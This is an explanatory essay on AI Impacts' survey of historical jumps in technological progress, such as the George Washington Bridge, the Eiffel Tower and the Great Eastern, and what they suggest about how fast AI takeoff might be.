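# Historical jumps in technological progress and what they imply for the speed of AI takeoff

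## The question about AI, and how the historical cases were chosen and measured

In discussions of artificial intelligence, takeoff speed means how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability and influence. Takeoff is usually said to start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. People discuss takeoffs lasting anywhere from minutes to centuries. They disagree partly about AI in particular, for instance how much AI systems will help to build their successors, and partly about technology in general, and whether inventions ever arrive so far ahead of earlier progress that nobody following the records could have expected them. Historical data can help with the general question. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that began in Berkeley, California, collected cases of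 abrupt progress, from pyramids to missiles, to judge how likely AI is to advance abruptly.

Researchers disagree on how to measure a takeoff. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the terminology, lists about a dozen proposals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from a roughly human-level system to one far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. He calls a takeoff slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses world economic output. He calls a takeoff slow if output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if it does not. A three-year transition is moderate by Bostrom's definition but could easily be fast by Christiano's.

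A sudden jump in AI progress would matter first because it would shorten the warning. People who expect next year's AI to be a little better than this year's can prepare by studying current systems, but much of that preparation would be useless if the next system represented decades of ordinary progress. A jump would also make a small lead more important. If progress is smooth, a laboratory six months ahead of its rivals has a somewhat better product, but if its next system is far above the trend, six months might be enough for a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), that outcome arguably requires a large jump in some measure of progress, and so does a future that depends on one critical moment of deployment.

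I say "arguably" because Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thought that somebody could take over the world without a step change in anything, though it seemed less likely. It is also unclear whether a lead would last. RAND, the American policy research organisation, contrasts two views of an early lead in AGI. In the first, rivals invest, imitate and catch up, as they have with earlier technologies, and only the speed of catching up is in doubt. In the second, AGI lets the leader entrench itself for good. A jump would establish who is ahead and by how much, but it would not show which view is right.

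### A jump, a steep climb and a short time

Writers on takeoff often run together three different properties of progress.

A jump, or discontinuity, is a new record that arrives at least ten years earlier than the previous trend predicted. Its size is the number of years by which it came early. In fast continuous growth, the trend is steep, so each record can far exceed the last and still be on trend. Calendar time is the number of months or years between two milestones, regardless of the shape of the curve between them.

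Two invented examples show how much the size of a jump can differ from the amount of growth. Suppose a machine's capacity has doubled every four months for years and continues to do so. It grows 64-fold over the next two years, but there is no jump, because extrapolating the exponential trend predicts that growth exactly. Now suppose the brightness of the world's best lamp has risen by one unit a year for a century, from zero to 100, and next year's model gains 30 units. The new lamp is only 30% brighter, but it represents a jump of 29 years, because it makes 30 years of progress at the old rate in one year.

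*Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares continuous AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is perfectly continuous but too steep to ski down safely. It discusses the work of Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy. In Davidson's model, AI improves smoothly with more computing power and better algorithms. The model estimates the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by value, to AI that could do all of them. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) gives about even odds that this takes less than three years and about a one in four chance that it takes less than one, assuming AGI arrives this century. Davidson called these probabilities unstable at the time, and they are now several years old. The argument that smooth progress can still cover the whole distance in months has held up better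 than the numbers.

A smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than one with a sharp break near the end. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that AI helps to build better AI throughout a smooth takeoff. When the break comes late, AI contributes little to its own development until then, so the early stretch takes longer.

How abrupt a change looks also depends on the scale at which one views it. *Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a true step from a cliff that only resembles a step from a distance. The industrial revolution is a real example of this difficulty. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* points out that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve, and so can be called continuous, but that on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution seems to come out of nowhere. Whether something counts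 as a jump depends on which earlier data the forecaster extends, and how. AI Impacts had to make that choice for every record it studied.

This limits what the historical cases can show about AI. Even if jumps are rare, a steep enough trend could produce a takeoff lasting less than a year. The effect of a jump, if they are common, would depend largely on when in AI's development it happened. One that ended well short of human ability might do more to alert people than to give anyone a decisive lead.

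### From a bounty to 38 trends

AI Impacts published the first version of its collection of historical cases in February 2015. That August, Grace (2015), in *Introducing research bounties*, offered money to anyone who could add to it. AI Impacts (2015) then knew of only two good cases, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. It would pay at least $50 for another, and up to $500 for one as good as nuclear weapons. An entry needed only a paragraph, with sources, of the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B". The metric is the quantity being tracked, such as the height of the tallest building. Ideally, the progress was more than twenty times the normal annual amount, happened within a year, and concerned a broad class of things. For example, fast adoption of a whole category of software was much more interesting than fast adoption of one version of a program.

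The scheme attracted some press. *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015) reported that AI Impacts had received money from Elon Musk and was founded by researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. The bounty closed in November 2016 with many entries still unchecked.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports around ninety suggestions in all as of December 2019. Besides those from bounty hunters, some came from people replying to questions on Facebook and Quora, or in conversation. The researchers found others by searching Google Images for graphs with an abrupt rise and noting what the graphs were about. Others turned up while somebody was investigating something else. Around fifty of the suggested trends were still unexamined or unfinished.

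The researchers then had to turn each suggestion into a metric with data. In AI Impacts' made-up example, if somebody reported that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997, the researchers might look for data on the strength of hooks over time, the yearly cost of hooks, or the number of fish that one hook could catch. The metrics they ended up with depended heavily on what data they could find, and many suggestions were dropped because nobody could locate figures. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which had its last large update in April 2020, describes a finished collection of 38 trends in about 21 areas. A trend here means the series of records on one metric together with the line or curve through them. Its primary authors were Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo.

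The historical cases were meant to be used in a standard forecasting method. A forecaster picks a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to learn from, and works out the base rate, which is how often an event happens in that class. Here the class is past technological trends and the event is a jump. The forecaster starts with the base rate and adjusts the estimate up or down using specific evidence about AI. Whether AI belongs in that class is disputed.

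The 38 trends are a poor sample for estimating a base rate, because the researchers picked them for looking discontinuous. Jumps are probably more common among them than among technological trends in general. AI Impacts was open about this. It aimed to learn how easy large jumps are to find and in what circumstances they arise, and it offers its frequencies only as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The true frequency could still be higher, because the researchers followed some of the trends over limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

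AI Impacts tried to exclude meaningless jumps, since anyone can construct a metric that contains one. One of its examples is the average weekly delivery of seltzer from a particular grocery to Grace's street, which jumped when her household discovered that the grocery had the cheapest seltzer. Another is the number of live fish in Times Square. The researchers also avoided near-copies of metrics they already knew contained a jump. If explosive power per gram jumps, then explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb will probably jump too, and counting both would inflate the total.

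AI Impacts looked only for jumps in progress that was already under way, and its most consequential exclusion was first appearances. Every metric that starts at zero must at some point rise above it, and measured against a past rate of zero, that first step is infinitely many years of progress. This happened, for example, when the first Xootr scooter left the factory and the number in the world went from zero to one. The exclusion also affects some famous inventions, such as powered flight. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* treats its arrival as a clear case of discontinuity, since there was little between not flying and flying. But the Wright brothers' 1903 flight cannot be a jump in the series of airspeed records, because it is the first point.

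A possible objection is that this excludes the kind of event that AGI would be. AI Impacts replies that an important novelty should also show up in some older and broader metric. If AGI arrived with a new trait that could transform the economy, then something people had long been improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump too. That seems right for most inventions one can think of, but it assumes that somebody is tracking the broad metric, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it may have failed to look properly at very broad ones.

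### The sum, worked on a bridge

For each new record, the researchers asked how many years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain, and then took off the years that had really gone by:

**size of jump in years = (new record − last record) ÷ past yearly rate − years since the last record**

In AI Impacts' example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new development then reaches 800 units. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five of those years have already passed, so the jump is 95 years. A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate, and one of at least 100 years counts as large.

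The subtraction at the end ensures that only progress beyond the trend counts. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress at once, the result is zero, because the technology has only returned to its trend.

The researchers calculated the past yearly rate as the average rate of progress between the first and last records in the stretch of history they took as the trend, rather than fitting a line through all the points. This keeps the arithmetic simple, and it means the rate depends only on two records, the one at the start of the stretch and the one just before the jump.

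The George Washington Bridge, which crosses the Hudson between New York and New Jersey, is a good worked example. The metric is the longest span, measured from one support to the next. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* (2020) uses this rather than total length because a builder with more money can add spans more easily than make each one longer, so a record span is better evidence of technological progress. In 1826 the Menai Suspension Bridge in Wales held the record at 577 feet. By 1929 the Ambassador Bridge at Detroit had raised it to 1,850 feet. Two years later the George Washington Bridge opened with a span of 3,501 feet, "virtually double" that of its largest predecessor, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *George Washington Bridge*.

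Between 1826 and 1929 the record rose by 1,273 feet, or 12.36 feet a year. The new bridge added 1,651 feet, which would have taken 133.6 years at that rate. Subtracting the two years since 1929 leaves a large discontinuity of about 132 years.

That result assumes that spans grow linearly, by the same number of feet each year. If they grow exponentially, by the same percentage each year, the calculation uses the logarithm of each span instead of the span itself. Growth from 577 to 1,850 feet in 103 years is about 1.1% a year, which doubles the record every 61 years. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record, a gain worth about 56 years of progress, so the jump shrinks to 54 years and the bridge moves from the large class to the moderate one. In their working figures, the researchers gave the exponential reading a weight of 40%. The weighted average of the two results is about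 101 years, just above the line between the two classes.

The starting date matters even more than the shape. Somebody could insist on using the whole history of bridges, back to a Roman span of 105 feet from 27 BC. The same formula then gives very different answers for the same bridge:

| Start of the trend | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1826 (577 feet) | 132 years | 54 years |
| 27 BC (105 feet) | about 1,850 years | about 430 years |

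The longer baseline is hard to defend. AI Impacts found that the record grew by an average of a quarter of a foot a year before 1826 and 35 feet a year after it, so a forecaster in 1929 had good reason to leave the Middle Ages out of the trend. But as the table shows, a jump quoted in years should come with the trend used to calculate it, because much of the size of a very large jump can come from very slow earlier growth.

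### Which curve, and how clear a break

The researchers used their judgement to choose each trend, within some general rules. According to AI Impacts, they assumed a trend was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and did not search for better-fitting curves. They generally treated a trend that did not bend upwards as linear. In doubtful cases they leaned towards exponential, which makes a jump at the end of a rising series look smaller. At each new record, they reassessed the past trend using only the data available up to then.

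Bridges fit these rules badly. AI Impacts treated their history as a series of straight segments, while admitting that the overall shape is close to neither a line nor an exponential. Small changes to the segments alter both the sizes of the jumps and which bridges qualify.

The researchers also needed a rule for a change of pace, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress, as opposed to a single jump. When the first surprising record appears, nobody can tell which of the two it is, so one record far above the trend did not lead them to expect faster progress from then on. After two in a row, they generally accepted that a new trend had begun, and measured from the third point onwards against the faster rate. When a field speeds up for good, its first two fast records are therefore both compared with the slow past, and a change of pace can be counted as one or two jumps.

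A single leap changes the average rate used to measure later jumps, even if it doesn't start a new trend. Including the George Washington Bridge in the series raises the average since 1826 from 12.36 feet a year to nearly 28. The Golden Gate Bridge took the record to 4,200 feet in 1937, a gain of 699 feet in six years. That gain equals 25 years of progress at the new average. Subtracting the six years that had passed leaves a jump of 19 years, the figure that AI Impacts reports. At the pre-1931 rate, the jump would have been about 51 years.

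Gaps in the data can also create apparent jumps. Suppose four successive improvements are each three years ahead of the trend, too little to qualify as a jump, and the records of the first three are lost. The fourth then appears as a jump of 12 years. The researchers therefore left out points where they suspected missing predecessors, and points with fewer than two earlier records for comparison. Where a source gave a range, they used the lower figure. For the bridges, they relied mostly on Wikipedia's lists and did not check their accuracy.

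With data like these, a formula alone will flag many unsurprising records. If a series is short or its points scatter widely, the next point will often miss any particular line through the earlier ones. The last step was therefore to decide whether each jump was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. There was no statistical test for this, and Grace (2020) says in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the verdicts were her own judgement. When the earlier trend was vaguer, a jump had to be larger to count as robust.

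Bridges show why the step was necessary. By the formula, the largest jump in the series is the Chakzam Bridge in Tibet, which opened in 1430 with a span of 449 feet, 2,230 years ahead of the earlier trend. But only a handful of earlier records exist, and nobody can be sure what other bridges stood at the time. The George Washington Bridge was only 132 years ahead, but the evidence for it is much better, because the records for the preceding century are reasonably full and the jump is clearly larger than the fluctuations in them. AI Impacts also marked five bridges, including Chakzam, that remained jumps under every linear trend it tried. Grace was stricter and accepted only the George Washington Bridge as a clear departure from the earlier trend.

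The bridge is one of ten events in the collection that produced a jump both large and robust. That list depends heavily on one person's judgment, so someone else might have produced a different one. Grace expected that more careful work would correct many details and might add or remove an event or two, and would have been surprised by a change of more than three. The bridge could be one of those removed, because someone who preferred the exponential trend would still count it as a clear break but not as a large one.

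### Describing the past or testing a forecaster

It is somewhat unclear whether a jump of 132 years measures how the record behaved or how wrong a sensible forecaster would have been. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, says that the team disagreed about this during the work and that he was confused about it for a while. The two are the same for most of the trends, but Korzekwa gives three situations in which they differ.

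Later data sometimes clarify a trend that was ambiguous at the time. When the first aeroplane flew non-stop across the Atlantic, steamship speeds could have been growing linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the growth was linear, and at that rate ships would have needed about 500 years to match the aeroplane. A forecaster at the time who assumed exponential growth would have been wrong by far fewer years.

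Historians sometimes have information that nobody had at the time. Builders in different parts of the world did not know of each other's longest spans or tallest towers, and governments kept weapons secret. Korzekwa thinks it plausible that nobody in 1945 knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear programmes.

Sometimes anyone familiar with the technology would have had better evidence than a graph of past progress. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic worked extremely badly. The second worked about as well as a good cable normally did, and by the formula it was nearly as great an advance on the first as the first had been on sending letters by ship. In the years between, a forecaster would have done better to ask when somebody would pay for another expedition than to extrapolate from past progress.

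The team chose description over simulated prediction for the time being. Other people can reuse a description for their own purposes and compare technologies more easily. A simulated prediction requires an imaginary forecaster, and it is hard to say what such a person would have expected from weapons research just before the atomic bomb. Korzekwa also argued that it is easier to start from a description and later work out which forecasting methods would have succeeded than to do the reverse.

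These are good reasons, but the choice has a drawback for the question about AI. People worry about a jump partly because it could come without warning, and a departure from a trend line is only indirect evidence that there was no warning. Work on the George Washington Bridge began in 1927, so when the Ambassador Bridge set the record two years later, the bridge that would nearly double it was already under construction.

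## Towers and ships: the Eiffel Tower, the Burj Khalifa and the Great Eastern

The George Washington Bridge's jump shrank from 132 years to 54 when the assumed trend changed from a straight line to an exponential. The choice of metric can matter far more for tall structures. The Eiffel Tower was about 9,450 years ahead of the earlier trend by one measure of height and 54 years ahead by another. The two measures differ in whether a church spire that has fallen still holds the record.

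### Four records for height

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* follows four records:

- The tallest structure ever built on land, measured to its tip. This includes radio and television masts that cables hold upright.
- The tallest freestanding structure ever built, also measured to the tip. Masts with cables drop out, but monuments, chimneys and observation towers stay in.
- The tallest freestanding structure standing at the time. When the record holder collapses, the record falls to the next tallest, and something shorter than the old champion can then set a new one.
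- The tallest building ever, where a building has floors and people live or work in it. The height runs to the architectural top, which takes in a spire but not an antenna.

The table gives the size of the jump in years for some of the main record-breakers.

| Structure | Tallest ever | Tallest ever freestanding | Tallest standing at the time | Tallest ever building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | 8,500 | 8,500 | 8,500 | not a building |
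| Washington Monument, 1884 | 106 | 106 | no jump | not a building |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | 9,450 | 9,450 | 54 | not a building |
| Singer Building, 1908 | no record | no record | no record | 383 |
| Empire State Building, 1931 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| KVLY television mast, 1963 | 20 | not freestanding | not freestanding | not a building |
| Burj Khalifa, 2009 | no jump | 32 | 35 | 90 |

The Singer Building, a New York office tower, reached 187 metres, 383 years ahead of the previous trend in building height, which had barely risen since the Middle Ages. But it was not a jump for structures in general, because the 300-metre Eiffel Tower had already stood in Paris for 19 years.

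### The Pyramid of Djoser

The oldest large jump in the collection, the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, also has some of the thinnest evidence. AI Impacts had only three earlier records and calculated the trend from the first and last, a 5-metre structure from around 10,000 BC and a 13-metre one from around 4000 BC. On that trend, the record height doubled about every 4,350 years. Djoser stood 62.5 metres tall, nearly five times the previous record, a gain that would have taken about 9,860 years at the old pace. Subtracting the 1,350 years since the previous record leaves a jump of about 8,500 years, which AI Impacts rounds up to 9,000.

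Three points are too few for a reliable trend, and other tall structures surely existed and left no trace. AI Impacts accepts that its early records are incomplete, but thinks the very large early jumps are unlikely to depend much on which records are missing. Even if a lost structure 30 metres tall had stood in 2700 BC, Djoser would still have been about 2,900 years early. To bring the jump below a hundred years, the lost structure would have had to be about 59 metres tall, nearly the height of Djoser itself. Grace counted the pyramid among the ten events whose jumps were both large and robust.

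It also began a period of faster growth. Within about a century, five successive pyramids raised the record from 13 metres to 146.5. The second, at Meidum, was another 1,074 years early by the formula, but Grace did not accept it as robust, because it is unclear what anyone should have expected after the first. Nobody then built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand years, and the structure that finally passed it in AI Impacts' data, Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, was only 13.5 metres taller.

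### The Eiffel Tower

The Washington Monument took the height record from Lincoln Cathedral in 1884, at 169.3 metres. AI Impacts estimated the past rate of growth by drawing a straight line from the 5-metre structure of 10,000 BC to the monument, a rise of 164.3 metres in 11,884 years, or about 1.4 centimetres a year. The Eiffel Tower reached 300 metres in 1889, five years after the monument. At the past rate, the extra 130.7 metres would have taken about 9,454 years, so the tower came about 9,450 years early.

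When a trend is this slow, very small gains equal centuries of progress. The Washington Monument was 9.3 metres taller than Lincoln Cathedral and came 573 years later, but still counts as a jump of 106 years.

The record for structures standing at the time has a different history. After Lincoln Cathedral lost its spire in 1548, shorter churches held the record. As their spires were damaged too, the record fell to 142 metres by 1647 and stayed there for more than two centuries. It was then broken by St Nikolai in Hamburg (147.3 metres, 1874), Rouen Cathedral (151 metres, 1876), Cologne Cathedral (157 metres, 1880) and the Washington Monument. From St Nikolai to the monument, the record rose 22 metres in ten years, or 2.2 metres a year. At that rate, the Eiffel Tower's extra height was equal to 59 years of progress. It was built five years after the monument, so the jump is 54 years.

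Grace accepted the 54-year figure as robust but rejected the 9,450-year one, because the series of all-time records had hardly any earlier trend to break from. The record rose sharply during one century in Egypt, then gained less than 23 metres in more than four thousand years. A line from 10,000 BC averages the sharp rise and the slow growth into a steady rate that never existed. Other trend lines are just as arbitrary and give very different answers. The Eiffel Tower is about 25,000 years early if the line starts at the tallest pyramid, and about 1,900 years early if growth since 10,000 BC is assumed to be exponential.

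The smaller figure rests on only four records from a single decade. But the tower added six times as much height as that whole decade had, so no reasonable line through the four points comes near the tower's height. Records also rose unusually fast in that decade. Starting the trend in 1647 instead would make the tower about 1,130 years early, so 54 years is probably at the low end.

The records for standing structures include stranger jumps than this one. In 1569, Beauvais Cathedral beat the record for structures then standing by two metres. The formula put it 138 years early because AI Impacts was still measuring against a trend line that began in 10,000 BC. By the same method, St Nikolai was 224 years early and Rouen 307. All three were shorter than Lincoln Cathedral had been in 1311, and Grace accepted none of them.

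This put the Eiffel Tower in the moderate class, despite the figure usually cited for it. Grace put four other events in that class: HMS Warrior, an iron warship of 1860; the Fairey Delta 2, a British aeroplane that set an airspeed record in 1956; metal pellets shot into space in 1957; and the Burj Khalifa.

### The Burj Khalifa

When the Burj Khalifa in Dubai reached its full height in 2009, it took all four records at once. The previous tallest freestanding structure was the CN Tower in Toronto, which reached 553 metres in 1975. The freestanding record had risen by an average of 4.2 metres a year since the Washington Monument. At that rate, the Burj Khalifa's extra 277 metres would have taken about 66 years. They took 34, so the record jumped 32 years ahead of its earlier trend.

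AI Impacts does not count the CN Tower as a building, so the previous record for buildings was Taipei 101's 509 metres, reached in 2004. The record had risen by an average of 3.4 metres a year since the Singer Building. The Burj Khalifa added 319 metres, equal to 95 years of progress at that rate, but only five years had passed, so the jump was 90 years.

The two results differ by 58 years. Half of the difference comes from the slower trend and larger gain among buildings, and half comes from subtracting elapsed time. Nobody had beaten the CN Tower for 34 years, so slightly more than half of the Burj Khalifa's gain over it only brought the record back to its trend.

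The Burj Khalifa was not a jump in the height record for all structures on land, because masts had held that record since 1954. The KVLY mast in North Dakota had reached 628.8 metres by 1963. If the record had kept rising at its average rate from 1884 to 1963, it would have reached the Burj Khalifa's height in about 1998, eleven years before the building did.

Grace accepted only the 90-year jump among buildings as robust. The freestanding series had no recent progress to extrapolate. The researchers judged the trend among buildings not very clear either, but the break from it was big. A mast supports little more than itself and its antennas, while a building has to hold people, lifts and floors. That is probably the best reply to the objection that a tower which was late by the standard of masts does not belong on a list of clear breaks. Skyscraper developers were competing for the building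 record, so a jump in that record is better evidence of what they could do.

### Will the Jeddah Tower be a jump?

The next record-holder is already under construction, so we can do the calculation in advance. The Jeddah Tower in Saudi Arabia will be about 1,000 metres tall and should pass the Burj Khalifa around the third quarter of 2028, according to *Future world's tallest tower faces El Niño challenge* (Kim, 2026). The exact height is not public. Thornton Tomasetti, the structural engineers, describe a design of more than 1,000 metres, and New Atlas puts it at 1,007.

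The finishing date is less certain than the height. Kim (2026) reported in *Future world's tallest building about to hit major construction milestone* that the tower stood at 484 metres in late October 2026 and that the contractor was adding four floors, or 16 metres, a month. One of its architects said that completion around August 2028 was "nominally" on track. At that rate, though, the tower would only just be passing the Burj Khalifa in August 2028 and would reach 1,000 metres in the middle of 2029. The floors get smaller towards the top, which helps, but the builders also have to change their method for the spire.

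If the Jeddah Tower reaches 1,000 metres in 2028, it will beat the Burj Khalifa's record by 172 metres. On AI Impacts' trend, extended to include the Burj Khalifa, the record for buildings has risen by 6.35 metres a year since 1908. At that rate 172 metres would take 27 years, but only 19 will have passed, so the tower will be eight years early, just short of a discontinuity. The records for freestanding structures and for all structures on land have both risen by an average of 5.3 metres a year since 1884. Against those trends the tower will be 13 years early, which is just enough for a discontinuity. The Jeddah Tower will therefore be a bigger jump among structures than among buildings, whereas the Burj Khalifa was a bigger jump among buildings.

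A few metres and a few months could change the result for buildings. If the tower reaches 1,007 metres and the Burj Khalifa is dated from its opening in 2010, the jump is slightly over ten years. Each year of delay shortens the jump by a year. Dezeen's *Construction on world's tallest skyscraper "officially restarts" in Jeddah* gives the original completion date as 2020. If the builders had met that date, the jump for buildings would have been 16 years.

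The choice of trend matters much more than such details. The Burj Khalifa nearly doubled the average rate against which the Jeddah Tower is measured. Against the rate up to 2004, the Jeddah Tower will be 32 years early. One could also argue that Taipei 101, which was 13 years early, and the Burj Khalifa were two jumps in a row, so that by AI Impacts' usual rule a faster trend had begun. The record rose by 34 metres a year from the Petronas Towers in 1998 to the Burj Khalifa. At that pace a 1,000-metre building was due in 2014, which would make the Jeddah Tower 14 years late.

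Whichever figure we use, the tower will not be a surprise, because its developers announced it in 2011. Forecasters could also have predicted a similar height without knowing about any particular project. Auerbach and Wan (2018), in *Forecasting the Urban Skyline with Extreme Value Theory*, modelled the heights of tall buildings as random draws above a threshold and estimated the largest draw. They predicted that the tallest building in 2050 would probably exceed 1,000 metres but not a mile, while the typical skyscraper would be no taller than before. Extending a straight line through AI Impacts' building records gives about 1,090 metres for 2050, within the same range.

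Their approach also suggests one reason height records are so uneven. A record is the most extreme case out of thousands, so if people build many more skyscrapers, the tallest will tend to be taller even if nobody gets better at building. How much taller depends on what a handful of developers decide.

### The Great Eastern

The SS Great Eastern is the collection's best example of an extreme case that depended on one designer. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the British engineer of railways, bridges and steamships, designed it with the shipbuilder John Scott Russell. The ship was 692 feet (211 metres) long and could carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. When it launched in 1858, it was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019).

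AI Impacts had no long series for the largest ships of every kind, so it used the largest Royal Navy warships from 1637 to 1876 as a proxy. Navies had good reasons to want large ships, which were harder to sink and carried more guns. The comparison would be unfair if merchant ships had already grown much bigger than warships. To check this, AI Impacts looked at the RMS Persia, the largest ship in the world at its launch in 1855, and found it only slightly bigger than the biggest warships.

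They measured size in two ways. One was displacement, the weight of water that a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. The other was tonnage by the "builder's old measurement", an English rule for estimating cargo capacity from a ship's length and breadth in feet:

**tonnage = (length − ⅗ × breadth) × breadth × ½ breadth ÷ 94**

The rule uses half the breadth in place of depth. The Persia was 398 feet long and 45 wide, which comes to 3,996 tons, and the Great Eastern was 692 feet long and 82 wide, or 22,990 tons. The Great Eastern's length and breadth were each less than double the Persia's, but its tonnage was nearly six times as great because capacity grows with the product of all three dimensions. The difference in displacement was similar, at 32,160 tons against 6,065 for the largest warship.

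Warship tonnage had grown from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, an exponential rate of 0.43% a year, or a doubling every 163 years. The Great Eastern was a little over two and a half doublings above the 1855 figure, equal to 419 years of growth at that rate. Subtracting the three years since 1855 leaves a jump of 416 years. Using displacement, the jump is 407 years.

As with the bridge, a long, slow baseline inflates the result, because the warships grew faster in the nineteenth century than before it. The jump falls to about 214 years if the exponential starts in 1804, and to about 112 if it starts in 1832, just before a burst of growth. Both figures are still over a century, so no exponential with a reasonable starting date makes the ship look ordinary. Grace counted the jump as both large and robust.

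### A curve that ends in 1869

A different type of curve nearly removes the jump. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises as the quantity gets larger, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. AI Impacts found that a hyperbola fits the warships well:

**tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)**

Here c and d are constants that set the slope and the starting point. Plotting one divided by the cube of the tonnage against the year gives points close to a straight line that slopes downwards. Extended from 1855, the line reaches zero in about 1869, when the tonnage would be infinite.

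On this hyperbolic curve, ship size reaches that of the Great Eastern only shortly before it becomes infinite, so the ship was 11 years ahead of the trend by tonnage and 13 by displacement. The naval series has eleven jumps in tonnage and six in displacement when the trend is linear or exponential, but none of these remain when it is hyperbolic.

The hyperbola becomes infinite in 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years ahead of the trend. Even an infinitely large ship would have scored 11 years, so the Great Eastern's score doesn't show that it was nearly normal. Close to the date at which a hyperbola becomes infinite, the size of a jump in years no longer distinguishes a big surprise from a small one.

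The hyperbola fits the data up to the 1860s better, but it was bound to fail because it predicted infinite size within a few years. The naval series runs seven years past that date and ends with HMS Inflexible, at 8,946 tons. Later ships provide a rough test of both curves. Extending the exponential from 1637 puts a ship of the Great Eastern's size in about 2274, and extending the hyperbola puts it in 1869. Liners overtook the Great Eastern in length in 1899 and in gross tonnage, a later measure of internal volume, in 1901. The hyperbola was therefore about 30 years too early and the exponential more than 370 years too late.

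So the exponential was a very bad forecast, which is partly why the figure is as high as 400 years. That figure fairly describes how far the ship was ahead of the growth trend of the previous two centuries, but it greatly overstates how long the world would have waited for such ships without Brunel.

Grace found it odd that Brunel built a ship as absurdly large as the Great Eastern within a decade or two of the date when the trend implied ships of unlimited size. Brunel might have known of the trend, or whatever was making ships grow might have kept them growing along it until builders hit some limit. Grace had no evidence for either explanation, and coincidence seems at least as likely.

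### A second analysis, by length

The researcher Nuño Sempere had already studied the ship separately, in *Discontinuity from the SS Great Eastern* (2019), and found a jump of about 40 years. His figure differs tenfold from that of AI Impacts because the two were calculated differently. Sempere used length and counted the years until another ship beat the record, from 1858 to 1899. AI Impacts worked out how long the earlier trend would have taken to reach the Great Eastern's size. Sempere's method has the advantage of needing no assumption about the shape of the trend, but it can't be applied until the record falls, and the result depends on what later shipbuilders chose to do. It also varies with the metric, since no liner beat the Great Eastern's passenger capacity until 1913.

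The main data in Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* cover passenger ships from the nineteenth century onwards, with a list of large sailing vessels as a check. Sempere left out ancient ships because their sizes are poorly recorded, and this affects the result considerably. The Thalamegos, from around 200 BC, was supposedly 115 metres long, and the Persia was only about six metres longer. A trend through those two ships would make the Great Eastern roughly 29,000 years early, for the same reason that the Eiffel Tower comes out 9,450 years early.

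Sempere noticed the case because it was surprising, so he concluded that it is not evidence of how often such cases occur. He thought it might show that one person, exploring or simply ignoring economic incentives, can produce a sizeable jump.

The incentives were certainly poor. The Great Eastern took in $120,000 on its first American venture, against $72,000 in overheads. The company had expected $700,000 and owed $5,000 a day in interest. A boiler explosion on the maiden voyage killed six people. Later a rock tore a nine-foot gash in the hull, and the ship was too big to repair by standard methods. According to Grace, its owners apparently never filled the cargo holds, and they ran it at a loss for years before selling it. It then laid the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866.

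### Size and the underlying technology

When Korzekwa later described some common patterns in major technological advances, he left out many of the records for structure height and ship size. He thought they happened mostly because somebody had the means and the desire to build something large with existing materials and methods. He concluded that the height of buildings had not tracked the underlying technology at all.

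Much of the history fits this explanation. The height record hardly moved in the four thousand years after the pyramids, though it is hard to believe that construction made almost no progress in that time. The record for standing structures fell after 1548 because spires came down and nobody replaced them with anything as tall. Shipbuilders could build the Great Eastern in 1858, but four decades passed before anyone thought a longer ship worth building.

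Some jumps in ship size do seem to have depended on new materials, though. The clearest example is HMS Warrior, which in 1860 was 77 years ahead of the exponential trend in tonnage and 59 years ahead in displacement. It was one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls. By then, wooden ships were close to their maximum size. HMS Mersey, a very long wooden frigate launched two years earlier, was so strained by its length and heavy machinery that its seams opened. According to AI Impacts, iron was plausibly a big enough innovation to cause an immediate jump in size. Brunel's Great Eastern also had an iron hull, so it too depended on a fairly new material.

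Similarly, the Burj Khalifa differs in structure from some of the classic skyscrapers, with a core of reinforced concrete braced by buttresses, according to Popular Science's *The tallest building in the world remains unchallenged*. Its architect, Adrian Smith, who also designed the Jeddah Tower, says structure is the most important thing in a building that tall, because the designer of a new record holder cannot know what problems will come up.

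A weaker version of Korzekwa's claim seems right. Technology limits how tall or large a thing can be, but most records fall well below the limit, at whatever size somebody was willing to pay for. A jump can then happen without any invention, when somebody decides to build much closer to the limit. A graph of past records would give little warning of that, because it doesn't show how far below the limit they were. This may partly explain why AI Impacts found more jumps in the sizes of objects than in its other trends.

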